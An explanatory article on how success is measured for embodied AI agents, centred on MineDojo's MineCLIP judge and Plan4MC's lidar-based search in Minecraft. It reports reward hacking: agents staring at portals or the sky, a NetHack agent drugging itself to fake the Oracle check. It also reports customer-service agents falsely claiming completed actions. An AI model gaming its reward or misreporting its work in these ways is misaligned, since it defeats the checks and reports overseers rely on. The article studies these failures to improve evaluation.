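# Evaluating open-ended embodied agents: task suites, success detectors and what a success rate measures

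## What counts as success in an open-ended world

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts through a real or simulated body. Examples include a household robot and a program that controls a video game character from a first-person view. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats a closed loop of perception, cognition and action as the core of the idea. The agent's actions change what it perceives next, and its body and the laws of physics limit what it can do.

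Researchers test many of these agents in open-ended environments, which allow an unlimited variety of goals and set no single score to maximise. These environments have no equivalent of a racing game's finishing line, so someone has to choose the goals and decide whether the agent reached them in each attempt.

Minecraft is a common choice for evaluating open-ended agents. In this video game, the player roams a computer-generated 3D landscape, mines materials, crafts tools and builds structures. Researchers like it because it has no built-in reward or fixed storyline, as Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) noted in *MINEDOJO* when they released thousands of Minecraft tasks for AI agents. One of those tasks, finding a cow and milking it, is a good running example.

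A task suite is a fixed collection of such tasks on which researchers compare agents. Each attempt at a task is an episode, which runs from a starting state until the agent stops or time runs out. Because the same agent may succeed in one episode and fail in the next, Fan and colleagues recommend running 100 episodes per task and reporting the percentage that succeed.

### Success predicates and other detectors

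The tidiest way to score an episode is a success predicate, which is code that reads the simulator's true state *s* and returns a label *f*(*s*), either 1 for success or 0 for failure. For the cow task, *f*(*s*) could be 1 when the agent's inventory contains a bucket of milk, and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the mean of these labels over all episodes. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long household-style jobs, gives this definition as a formula and also reports the share of required subgoals completed. Subgoals that are checked separately are often called milestones, and they can earn an agent partial credit.

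Even with so simple a function, the evaluator must choose when to apply it. If the agent milks the cow and then drinks the milk, a check on the final state returns 0 because the bucket is empty, while a check at every step would have recorded a success when the bucket was full. The evaluation in *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate robots, tests the predicate at every simulation step and keeps a success once recorded, whatever happens afterwards. Some tasks need a stricter rule. In one task of *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robot-manipulation benchmark, the agent fails if a ball leaves its circle, even if the ball later rolls back. Identical behaviour could therefore get different success rates in two suites.

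A predicate also needs a readable world state and a goal that someone can write as code. The goal of another Minecraft task, "Build a haunted house with zombie inside", has no obvious formula. Physical robots have the more basic problem of getting no automatic signal when an action fails. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts this with software, where a command returns an exit code and a failed test prints an error.

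So researchers turn to other success detectors, a term that covers any procedure for labelling an episode as success or failure. Several could serve for the cow:

- A sensor reading. The Minecraft simulator of Fan and colleagues offers a lidar, a ranging sensor that returns the true type of whatever the agent is looking at. They class it as privileged information, meaning facts that the agent's own senses would not give it, and exclude it from the benchmark's specification.
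- A vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text or with a score. Someone shows it the recording and asks whether the player milked a cow.
- On-screen text, if the game prints a message or a counter when the event occurs.
- A human judge who watches the recording.
- The agent's own report that it has finished.

Most of these checks rely on a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the outcome or ability being evaluated. For example, a lidar reading may show that a cow is two blocks away, but not whether the agent collected any milk.

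The agent's own report is the easiest measure of success to obtain, and the one I would trust least. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by text agents doing customer-service work such as refunds and reservations. In 616 of them, or 35.6%, the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed an action that, according to the record, had not happened. These agents had no bodies, so the rate for robots may differ. Neither *OpenRUA* nor *Mind2Act World* accepts an agent's declaration of completion as evidence of success.

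### When the label is wrong

Any detector can produce false positives, which are failed episodes it labels as successes, and false negatives, which are successful episodes it labels as failures. Suppose a vision-language model scores 100 episodes of the cow task, and someone has independently established the true outcome of each. The counts below are invented.

| | Agent milked a cow | Agent did not | Total |
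|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it a success | 36 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 45 |
| Detector labels it a failure | 4 (false negatives) | 51 (true negatives) | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the detector labels correctly: 36 out of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the same share for true failures: 51 out of 60, or 85%. The measured success rate is 45%, although the agent succeeded in only 40% of its episodes. If *p* is the true success rate, then

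measured rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*),

which here gives 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.45. (Solving for *p* turns this into a correction, provided that someone has estimated both error rates on comparable episodes.)

The error, five points here, depends on how often the agent succeeds. With this detector, an agent that never milks a cow would score 15%, and one that succeeds 5% of the time would score about 19%. On hard tasks, where most episodes fail, false positives can make up most of the score. At a true rate of 60%, false positives and false negatives happen to cancel, so the measured rate is exactly 60% even though 12 of the 100 labels are wrong. A correct average is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct, which matters to anyone who wants to train on the episodes labeled as successes.

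Detector errors also distort comparisons between agents. Two agents with true success rates of 40% and 60% would score 45% and 60%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. Their order stays the same only because the detector is assumed to be equally accurate on both agents. If one agent's failures look more like successes than the other's, the ranking can flip.

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) illustrates how often a robot's own sensors can mistake failure for success. In simulation, a scripted two-armed robot tried to transfer a cube or insert a peg, while random shifts in the object's position and friction caused some attempts to miss. A simple check on the robot's internal readings flagged apparent successes, which Bedi compared with the object's true position. Of 500 flagged episodes for each task, 238 cube transfers (47.6%) and 159 peg insertions (31.8%)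 were actually failures.

Those percentages describe the top row of a table like the one above, where the invented detector has 9 false positives among 45 flagged successes, or 20%. Bedi kept only the flagged episodes, so the percentages cannot be used to calculate the flag's sensitivity or specificity. They also do not estimate how often robots in general are wrong, since milder disturbances would presumably have produced fewer failures.

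In the second stage of the experiment, Bedi trained new detectors to pick the false successes out of the flagged pool. A detector using only joint velocities caught 97% of them in the cube task and 65% in the peg task. One using a camera image of the final state caught 99% and 94%. The more general result is that detector accuracy depends on the task as well as the detector, so a figure obtained on cubes can't be applied to pegs. Bedi also warns that the joint-velocity figures are upper bounds, because the simulator added no sensor noise.

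All of this assumes that someone knows whether the agent succeeded. A success oracle is a detector whose labels everyone treats as always correct. In simulation, the success predicate usually serves as the oracle, but it can be wrong. For example, a predicate that required a full bucket in the *first* inventory slot would fail an agent that had put it in the second.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from a neighbouring field, agents that operate websites and desktop software. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 episodes that automatic checkers had scored as failures. Two AI models reviewed every episode, and two groups of people reviewed those on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of the rest. In 16 episodes (10.7%), the agent had actually done the task. In another 7 (4.7%), no agent could have succeeded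 because the task or its environment was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

The false-negative rate varied widely with the design of the check. OSWorld, a desktop suite, inspects the final state of the machine much as a success predicate does. Its checkers missed valid solutions in 8 of 57 episodes. WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in business software, had no false negatives in 24 episodes. I suspect the number of valid ways to finish a task explains much of the difference, and in that respect Minecraft is closer to OSWorld. The audit sampled only recorded failures, so it gives no estimate of false positives.

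### When the label is right and the inference is wrong

In the version of the cow task that Fan and colleagues ran, the agent starts with an empty bucket, and the simulator places a cow, a sheep and a pig nearby. If the agent walks up to the cow and milks it, the predicate correctly returns 1, but this success doesn't show that the agent can find a cow when none is nearby.

When an agent starts near a cow, its success is little evidence that it can search a landscape for one. It does show that the agent can pick the right animal out of three and use the bucket on it, which agents trained on the final success signal alone never managed. Even a detector with 100% sensitivity and specificity would not make the score a measure of search. For that, the agent would have to start a long walk from the nearest cow. The suite deliberately varies starting conditions, and some of its prompts specify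 that the animal is nearby, so taking the score for a measure of search would be the reader's mistake.

Psychologists have long studied this kind of mistake. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the founding paper on the subject, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety, for example, is a construct that nobody observes directly and no single outside measure defines, so a claim that a test measures it has to rest on a pattern of evidence.

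In their example, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore checks whether the scores also correlate with ratings of tenseness, and whether they are unrelated to vocational aims. Similarly, "this agent milks a nearby cow in 40% of episodes" only describes a result, but "this agent can search" attributes an ability to the agent and so requires more evidence.

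Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure, and AI researchers have begun to check for it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) used correlations to check construct validity, as Cronbach and Meehl had suggested. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank AI models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do. This pattern did not always hold across 56 benchmarks. For example, model rankings on one social bias test matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests.

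*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two useful terms for evaluating agents. An evaluation has outcome validity when a positive result means that the agent did the task. A task has task validity when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the target capability. A wrong label violates outcome validity. The nearby cow violates task validity if the target capability is search, because an agent can succeed without searching. The missing battery also violates task validity, because an agent with the target capability still can't solve the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks assessed in the paper, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

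Their best-known case also shows that the two can be hard to tell apart. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts these episodes as successful if the booking database ends up unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Whether the success label is wrong can be settled only once someone has said exactly what the task is. If the task was to leave the database alone, the label is right, and the mistake is to infer that the agent understands ticketing rules. The label is wrong if the task was to recognise the request as impossible and decline it. Zhu and colleagues list the flaw under both headings.

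Two detectors can therefore disagree without either being broken. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that automatic scores, AI judges and checks on the agent's record are not interchangeable measures of one "success", because handling the task, respecting the rules and making the right commitment are separate attributes. An inventory check and a human viewer could disagree about an agent that slaughters two cows before milking the third, and both could be correct about what they were measuring.

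Exact labels also don't show what an agent was relying on. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, found that the success rate in a set of text-based household games cannot distinguish an agent that perceives from one that follows a routine. One response is to evaluate how the agent reached the result as well as the result itself. *ROAM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that must explore a space before answering questions about it, reports separately on whether the answer was correct and whether the agent observed the required targets and searched the required area.

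The separation matters there because the answers have generous margins. A distance estimate passes if it is within two metres or 20% of the truth, whichever is larger. An agent that guessed four metres without looking would therefore be marked correct for any true distance between two and six metres. Tightening the margin would catch some lucky guesses, but it would also start to fail observers who had looked. People estimating from images alone stayed within the default tolerances in 110 of 120 judgments. For the cow, the equivalent would be a second check that the agent had travelled and brought a cow into view before it used the bucket.

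## MineDojo: simulator checks and a video model as judge

The cow task comes from MineDojo, the Minecraft simulator and task suite that Fan and colleagues released in 2022. Of its 3,142 tasks, 1,581 are programmatic, meaning that code can check whether the agent has succeeded. Another 1,560 are creative tasks that code can't check, so Fan and colleagues trained a video model, MineCLIP, to judge them. The remaining task is to finish the game by killing the Ender dragon, which code can also check but which takes human players about eight hours. MineCLIP also produced the reward the agents learned from, so the same model both trained and graded them on the creative tasks.

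### Tasks that code can check

Fan and colleagues define a programmatic task by five components:

*T* = (*G*, 𝒢, *I*, *f*ₛ, *f*ᵣ)

*G* is the goal in English and 𝒢 is a set of written hints. *I* fixes the initial conditions, such as the agent's inventory, the terrain and the weather. *f*ₛ is the success predicate, and *f*ᵣ is an optional dense reward, which scores every step to give a learning agent feedback on its progress. Few tasks have a dense reward because writing one by hand takes a lot of work.

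Collecting wool is a typical harvest task. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that used the suite to train agents, says that a harvest episode ends in success once the agent has obtained the specified quantity of the item. MineDojo's official documentation, *Benchmarking Suite*, lists four versions of the wool task, with or without shears in the inventory and with or without a sheep nearby. All four require the same item and differ only in *I*. In the easiest version, the agent has to recognise a sheep, walk up to it and shear it. In the hardest, it must craft the shears and search the landscape for a sheep.

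In one combat task, the agent starts in the Nether, Minecraft's underworld, with a diamond sword, a shield and diamond armour. It has to fight a zombie pigman, and *f*ₛ returns 1 only when it has killed one. The hand-written reward for this task also counts hits, giving 5 points for each valid hit and 200 for the kill.

Even an exact predicate can fail to match the prompt. One of the suite's 213 "tech tree" tasks, in which the agent works its way up to better tools, has the prompt "find material and craft a wooden sword". According to the MineDojo documentation, the episode counts as a success only if the agent also uses the sword, so an agent that crafts it and stops fails despite doing what the prompt asked.

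### Why the creative tasks have no predicate

A creative task consists only of (*G*, 𝒢, *I*), without either function. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of these tasks, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the other 302 with the language model GPT-3. Many are building projects, such as "make a football stadium". Players can build a stadium in many ways, and a rule strict enough to reject a walled field would probably also reject some good stadiums.

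Other creative tasks have a clear goal, but checking it takes a lot of computation. For example, the simulator has no list of where the oceans are in a randomly generated world, so it can't easily confirm that the agent has found one. Code could search the world block by block, but Fan and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation. The "creative" label therefore reflects how hard a task is to check more than how creative it is. Tasks with this label make up half the suite, and people or a model must score them.

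### How MineCLIP scores a video

MineCLIP builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a caption. Fan and colleagues started from CLIP's weights and fine-tuned its last layers on narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube. They used 640,000 pairs, each with a clip of up to 16 seconds and the words the narrator spoke at about the same time. A keyword filter kept only passages that mentioned something in the game, such as a block or an animal.

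One part of the model converts a clip into a vector, a list of 512 numbers, and another part does the same for text. Training compares each clip's vector *v* with the vector *t* of its own transcript and with those of the other transcripts in the same batch. It tries to increase the fraction

exp(*v*·*t*/λ) / Σ exp(*v*·*t*′/λ),

where the sum runs over all the transcripts in the batch, including the right one, and λ is a constant. The fraction is close to 1 when the clip matches its own transcript much better than any other. A second term does the same in the opposite direction, from transcripts to clips.

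Nobody labelled the clips as successes or failures. The model learns which words go with which footage. Narrators talk about cows when cows are on screen, whether or not anyone is milking them. Jiang and colleagues also found that the transcripts often didn't match the footage at all.

To score an agent, MineCLIP takes the latest 16 frames of the agent's view and compares them with the goal and some decoy prompts. For "shear a sheep", the decoys might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The output is a probability *P* that the goal is the prompt that fits. With *N* prompts in all, guessing would give 1/*N*, so the reward is

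*r* = max(*P* − 1/*N*, 0).

With four prompts, a probability of 0.70 earns a reward of 0.45, and a probability of 0.20 earns nothing.

This formula worked for animals and monsters, which move around. With static objects such as a portal, it could lead the agent to "stare at the object of interest" without going any closer, because every step with the portal in view earned more reward. For the creative tasks, Fan and colleagues therefore switched to rewarding the change in probability, *r*ₜ = *P*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁. Over an episode, these differences sum to the last probability minus the first, so an agent gains nothing more by continuing to stare at the portal.

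The simulator graded the programmatic tasks, so they test MineCLIP as a reward without using its own scores to measure success. Fan and colleagues trained agents on MineCLIP's score plus a bonus for actual success. These agents milked a cow in 64.5% of episodes, against 62.8% for agents trained on a hand-written reward that used the simulator's privileged lidar. They did worse at shearing sheep (12.1% against 52.3%). Agents trained with ordinary CLIP in place of MineCLIP scored 0.0% on all eight programmatic tasks in the experiment. These results show that MineCLIP can be a useful training signal.

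### Agreement with people on four tasks

Fan and colleagues labelled each episode of a creative task a success if MineCLIP's average reward over the episode exceeded a threshold. To test these labels, human judges put together 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories (recordings of an agent's behaviour) for each of four tasks.

The measure of agreement was the F1 score. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

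F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

usually multiplied by 100. A perfect judge scores 100. On a set that is half successes, a judge that approved everything would score 66.7, which is a better floor to keep in mind than zero.

MineCLIP has two variants. One averages the 16 frames, and the other uses an attention layer that accounts for their order. Fan and colleagues used the attention variant as the judge. The table gives its F1 scores, followed by the success rates it assigned to agents trained on each of three rewards.

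| Task | F1 of the judge | Trained on MineCLIP (attention) | Trained on MineCLIP (averaging) | Trained on ordinary CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 98.7 | 37.4% | 89.8% | 26.3% |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 33.4% | 54.3% | 9.9% |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 91.6% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Lay carpet | 97.4 | 97.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% |

The lowest F1 score, 97.4, still shows very good agreement, with about five wrong labels in 200. Ordinary CLIP agreed this well only on oceans, where it scored 98.4. It scored 80.6 on holes and below the floor of 66.7 on portals and carpets.

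The test has some weaknesses. Fan and colleagues set the threshold on the same 200 trajectories that they used to measure agreement. They used K-means to split the scores into two clusters, without using the human labels, and put the threshold midway between the cluster centres. Reusing the trajectories this way is much less serious than tuning the threshold to the labels. But a set with equal numbers of successes and failures suits the method, and an agent that succeeds in 5% of its episodes produces a very different mixture. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the thresholds were never published, so other researchers can't reproduce the grading exactly.

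It is also unclear what counted as finding a portal. The task description says the agent must approach the portal and go through it into the Nether. MineCLIP's prompt was only "find a nether portal", and Fan and colleagues don't say which standard the human judges applied. If the judges counted seeing a portal as success, the F1 score of 98.7 measures agreement on an easier task than the one described.

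Agreement fell on more complicated goals. In another test, Fan and colleagues labelled 50 YouTube segments for each of five tasks and ran the judge on these and a set of negative examples. The F1 score was 95.9 for riding a minecart and 91.4 for building a fence, but 78.7 for a farm and 63.7 for a house. If there were as many negative examples as positive ones, a judge that approved everything would have scored slightly higher on houses. Most of the 1,560 creative tasks are also much more like building a house than digging a hole.

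Fan and colleagues write that MineCLIP agrees well with people "on a subset of tasks we investigate", describe it as a proof of concept and recommend human judgment as an important alternative. Their conclusion is less careful and calls it a good automatic metric for creative tasks in general. The narrower claim is a fair response to the objection that four tasks can't represent 1,560, but it leaves open whether the labels stay accurate on those four tasks for an agent trained to raise MineCLIP's score.

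### How training can break an accurate judge

A detector's specificity depends on the failures it is given. Suppose that failed episodes show several kinds of behaviour, that a share *w* of the failures show a given kind, and that the detector wrongly approves that kind with probability *e*. Then

specificity = 1 − Σ *w* × *e*,

where the sum runs over the kinds of behaviour. Training leaves every *e* as it was, but it can change the *w*s enormously.

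In a hypothetical case, agents fail in two ways: they wander, or they stare at a particular texture. The detector wrongly counts 1% of the wandering episodes and 90% of the staring episodes as successes. If 99% of the failures in the test set are wandering, specificity is about 98%, and the detector looks excellent. If an agent is then trained on the detector's score, staring earns reward far more often than wandering, so the agent stares more. Once 80% of its failures are staring, specificity is about 28%, even though the detector hasn't changed and the original test was correct for the episodes it contained.

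For this reason, the agreement test doesn't establish that the success rates in the table are accurate. People assembled the trajectories used in the test, and half of them were successes. The success rates come from other episodes, produced by agents for which MineCLIP was the only source of reward. Fan and colleagues report no human check of those episodes. They ran 600 per task for each reward (200 for each of three training runs), and having people label even 100 of them would have largely shown whether the success rates were accurate.

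Other experiments show that agents find such weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues trained an agent to hunt chickens, using the released MineCLIP to supply the reward. The agent tended to keep looking at the sky, which evidently earned a high reward, and it never killed a chicken. They knew this because hunting is a programmatic task, graded by the simulator. After they retrained MineCLIP's architecture on cleaner pairs of video and text, the success rate rose to 15.3%, so poor training data probably explains part of the problem.

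Newer and larger models can still give high rewards to agents that fail. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model to give a yes-or-no reward in a robot assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) studied robots that learn from a model's judgment alone. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly by rating success as high when it was actually low. The paper's own specialised model more often failed by giving a reward too flat or noisy to learn from, which is much easier to notice.

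Success predicates written in code can be exploited too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of episodes because it had learned to take a drug that causes hallucinations. The predicate looked for an Oracle symbol next to the agent, and the hallucinations could produce one when no Oracle was there. Earlier, less capable algorithms had never discovered this trick. A success predicate is still easier to protect against exploits than MineCLIP, because someone can read the code and repair it.

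### What can be inferred from the creative scores

The agents in the table were not necessarily cheating. If they had found an easy way to fool the judge, they would probably have scored high on every task, but the agents trained on the attention variant, which was also the judge, passed only about a third of their portal and ocean episodes. Agents trained on the averaging variant did better on both tasks, even though the attention variant graded them. Training an agent on the judge evidently doesn't guarantee it a high score. This is only partly reassuring, because the two variants started from the same weights and learned from the same kind of data, so they may make the same mistakes.

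The hole-digging score of 91.6% illustrates a milder problem. Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own agent on MineCLIP's reward for this task. It tended to dig out one block, then stand beside the shallow hole and look at it. An agent trained on a different reward stood in the hole and kept digging downwards. Jiang and Lu accept both as reasonable interpretations of "dig a hole", and they are probably right, but a reader who sees the score may imagine the deeper hole.

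The comparison with ordinary CLIP is harder to interpret because MineCLIP graded both agents, but only one of them had trained on scores from the MineCLIP family. If the CLIP-trained agent dug a good hole in a way that CLIP scored highly and MineCLIP did not, the attempt would count as a failure and lower the agent's success rate in the table, even though it had done the task.

Jiang and colleagues measured an advantage of this kind. They trained one agent to dig holes using MineCLIP's reward and another using the reward from CLIP4MC, their modified version of MineCLIP, then scored both with MineCLIP. As they expected, the MineCLIP-trained agent had the higher average reward. But when the threshold was set so that this agent passed about 90% of its episodes, the other agent was not far behind, so the advantage in pass rate seems to have been modest. It could be larger over an agent trained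 with ordinary CLIP, which is less closely related to MineCLIP than CLIP4MC is.

The CLIP-trained agents were probably still worse, since they also scored zero on the eight programmatic tasks, which were graded without MineCLIP. I would therefore accept the ranking for holes and carpets but put little weight on the size of the gap. For portals, the difference between 37.4% and 26.3% is smaller than the variation between training runs of the same agent, so it wouldn't establish a ranking under any judge.

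On the ocean task, CLIP's labels agreed almost perfectly with people's (F1 of 98.4), yet the agent trained on its reward found an ocean in only 9.9% of episodes, as measured by MineCLIP. The agent may have exploited flaws in CLIP's score, or the score may have given it too little guidance when it was far from water. Either way, CLIP's accuracy on curated recordings was a poor predictor of how well its reward worked in training.

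### Does the reward rise as the agent gets closer?

If MineCLIP mostly responds to which objects are on the screen, its reward should increase only weakly as the agent approaches its target. Two later studies, which share two authors, measured this. Both proposed a replacement for MineCLIP's reward, so the researchers had an interest in finding fault with it.

Jiang and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of a cow hunt and compared the reward with the cow's size in the agent's view, which is only a proxy for distance. The correlation was 0.62 for the released MineCLIP and 0.81 for CLIP4MC, which they trained to take size into account. They estimated size with a modified copy of MineCLIP, so the measurement isn't fully independent of the model under test.

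Jiang and Lu used the true distance from the simulator, over 10,000 steps for each of four animals. They describe MineCLIP's reward as "uncorrelated" with distance, illustrating the point with three frames from one episode. Their own measurements are less damning:

| Target | MineCLIP's reward | Jiang and Lu's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | −0.374 | −0.704 |
| Sheep | −0.585 | −0.701 |
| Pig | −0.460 | −0.761 |
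| Chicken | −0.544 | −0.835 |

These are rank correlations, where −1 means that the reward always rises as the distance shrinks and 0 means that there is no consistent trend. MineCLIP's correlations are moderate, and they may overstate how well its reward tracks distance, because Jiang and Lu set the distance to infinity whenever the animal was out of sight. On that data, a reward that depended only on whether a cow was visible would still correlate negatively with distance. The results are therefore compatible with a reward that gives little guidance once the animal is in view.

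The effect on training depends on the task. Milking a cow takes only a single interaction, and the agents Jiang and colleagues trained with the released MineCLIP reward did it in 84.1% of episodes. Hunting requires the agent to chase a fleeing animal and hit it repeatedly, and their agents' success rates ranged from 0.0% for chickens to 28.5% for sheep. In Jiang and Lu's experiments, the success rate was at most 5.3% on any hunting task. Yet Fan and colleagues had reported 83.5% for hunting cows. The three teams used different episode lengths and training methods, and Fan and colleagues also had the agent imitate its own best episodes, so these failures can't all be due to the reward.

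Staring is a common outcome when a learned reward gives credit for nearly completing a task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent trained on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the reward model gave credit for that position, and completing the level would have ended the reward. *MARVL* (2026) calls rewards from vision-language models a rapidly growing direction, so the problem is not limited to old games. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) proposes using the models only to detect success, not to measure progress. That removes the reward for getting close, but false positives would remain a danger, since the robot assembly failure described above happened with a yes-or-no reward.

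MineCLIP's weak tracking of distance matters less when the model is used only as a judge, provided that success is visible on the screen, as it is in all four tasks of the agreement test. An ocean fills the view, a portal looks distinctive, and holes and carpets stay where the agent put them. The test included no task like chicken hunting, where a judge would have to distinguish a kill from a chase that leaves the chicken alive.

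## Plan4MC: lidar as the test of whether a target was found

*Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Plan4MC, a Minecraft agent that uses MineDojo's simulated lidar to decide when a search has succeeded. A real lidar only measures distances, but the simulated one also identifies whatever it hits, so it detects a cow far more directly than MineCLIP does.

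### What the lidar returns

A researcher who switches on the lidar supplies a list of rays, each with a pitch (angle up or down), a yaw (angle left or right) and a maximum distance. Both angles are relative to where the agent is looking. If a ray hits a cow 12 blocks away, the lidar returns the name "cow" and the distance. For a block, it also returns the coordinates and properties such as whether the block can burn.

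The sensor's documentation, MineDojo's *Privileged Observation*, includes an example with rays in every direction at 15-degree intervals, so the agent can detect a cow behind it. MineDojo restricts such privileged observations "in favor of fairness" and suggests other uses for them, such as scripting a bot that chops trees.

The line between fair and privileged information is slightly blurred. According to MineDojo's *Observation Space*, the standard observations include the true names of the blocks in a 3 × 3 × 3 cube around the agent, so an agent standing against a tree can identify the wood without looking at it. But the cube extends only one block in each direction and doesn't cover animals, so it is little help in a search.

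### How Plan4MC searches

Plan4MC breaks each task into basic skills of three types: finding a target, manipulating it (milking or mining, for example) and crafting. A planner picks the next skill from a graph that records what each skill requires and yields. The skill for finding cows yields "cow nearby", which the planner treats much like an item in the inventory. If the agent then fails to get the milk, the planner can send it to find a cow again.

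The finding skill has four steps:

1. One policy chooses a place to explore. Its only input is the list of positions the agent has already visited, and its training reward was a point for every new 10 × 10 patch of ground.
2. A second policy walks there, using the agent's view and the coordinates of the chosen place.
3. The agent repeats these two steps until the target appears in its lidar.
4. The walking policy takes the target's location from the lidar and goes there, ending up within three blocks of it.

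The agent explores the same way whatever its target, so it doesn't favor grassland over a beach when looking for a cow. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The lidar is a success detector in the third step, where it determines when exploration has worked, and part of the agent in the fourth, where it supplies the destination. Without the lidar, the agent could walk past a cow in the middle of its view.

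Plan4MC also used lidar readings in its training rewards for fighting and mining, but this matters less for interpreting the results than its need for lidar during the test. Fan and colleagues used lidar in hand-written rewards too, and an agent trained that way can still be tested without the sensor.

### Results with and without the finding skill

Yuan and colleagues tested Plan4MC on 40 tasks in four groups, with 30 episodes per task and a limit of 3,000 to 12,000 steps per episode. Cows and sheep started up to 30 blocks away in the tasks with animals. For comparison, they ran a version that skipped every finding skill and used the manipulation skills for searching too.

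| Task group | With the finding skill | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting trees to craft basic items | 41.7% | 18.7% |
| Mining stone | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Mining iron ore | 26.7% | 24.3% |
| Interacting with animals | 32.0% | 17.0% |

Averaged over the four groups, the success rate was about 32% with the finding skill and 17% without it. The gap nearly disappears for iron ore, as expected, because Plan4MC has no finding skill for ore. It explores only the surface and has a separate skill for digging.

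The paper says that the version without the finding skill did worse on all the tasks, but in its table of individual results that version did slightly better on three iron tasks (the ingot, the pressure plate and the bucket) and tied on two others. Each of those three differences is about two episodes out of 30, too few to suggest that the finding skill does any harm.

The success rate for milk was 83% with the finding skill and 57% without it. The difference is much larger for a single use of the milking skill, which worked 71% of the time after a search and 7% of the time without one. Agents without the finding skill probably still succeeded in so many episodes because they could come across a cow by chance at some point in their 3,000 steps.

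This comparison removes the exploration policy, the lidar and the final approach together, so it can't show how much each contributes. Exploration has some value of its own. Over 1,000 steps on flat grassland, the agent's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 26 blocks with the finding skill, 18 with a scripted walk with random turns, and 7 with random actions. Searching was still hard with the lidar. In the three long tasks that Yuan and colleagues examined step by step, many episodes failed when the agent had to find logs or stone. The experiment lacks a version with the same exploration policy and an ordinary image-based detector.

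The comparison with MineAgent, the learning method from the MineDojo paper, has a similar problem. MineAgent scored between 0.0% and 17.1% on the four groups, but it had no separate finding skill and so no lidar to guide a search. Part of Plan4MC's lead may come from the lidar.

### What a full bucket establishes

In 38 of the 40 tasks, the agent must obtain an item, so the final check is of its inventory. In the other two, it must place a crafting table or a furnace nearby. When the task is to get milk, a false lidar detection or a missed cow can waste steps, but neither can put milk in the inventory. Lidar errors are therefore more likely to lower the final success rate than to raise it.

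The 83% success rate is good evidence that the complete system, including lidar, can get milk from a cow that starts up to 30 blocks away. This is a harder search than in the MineDojo experiments, where the cow started within 10 blocks. The result also shows that the agent makes some use of vision. Once the agent is close, the milking policy works from the image and a few readings such as compass direction and location, so it presumably has to see the cow to aim at it.

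Plan4MC's success rate does not show that the agent can find a cow by sight. An agent that could not tell a distant cow from a distant pig could get the same score, because the lidar identifies the animal for it. Yuan and colleagues are open about using the sensor, and their main claims concern planning and efficient learning.

### Could a vision model replace the lidar?

Yuan and colleagues believe a computer-vision model could serve as the success detector for the finding skill, but they did not test this. They cite SuccessVQA, which uses a vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about whether an agent succeeded. A "yes" could end the exploration, but it would not supply the coordinates for the fourth step. To replace lidar fully, the model would also have to estimate where the cow is, or the walking policy would have to learn to approach the cow from images.

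The nearest available test comes from object-goal navigation, in which an agent must reach an object such as a chair in an unfamiliar building. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared vision models for identifying objects in simulated homes while keeping the exploration rule fixed. Fine-tuning a standard detector, Mask R-CNN, on the same kind of homes raised the success rate from 77.7% to 83.8% with one exploration rule and from 71.2% to 79.9% with another. YOLO11, a newer general-purpose detector, did slightly worse than the standard Mask R-CNN under both rules.

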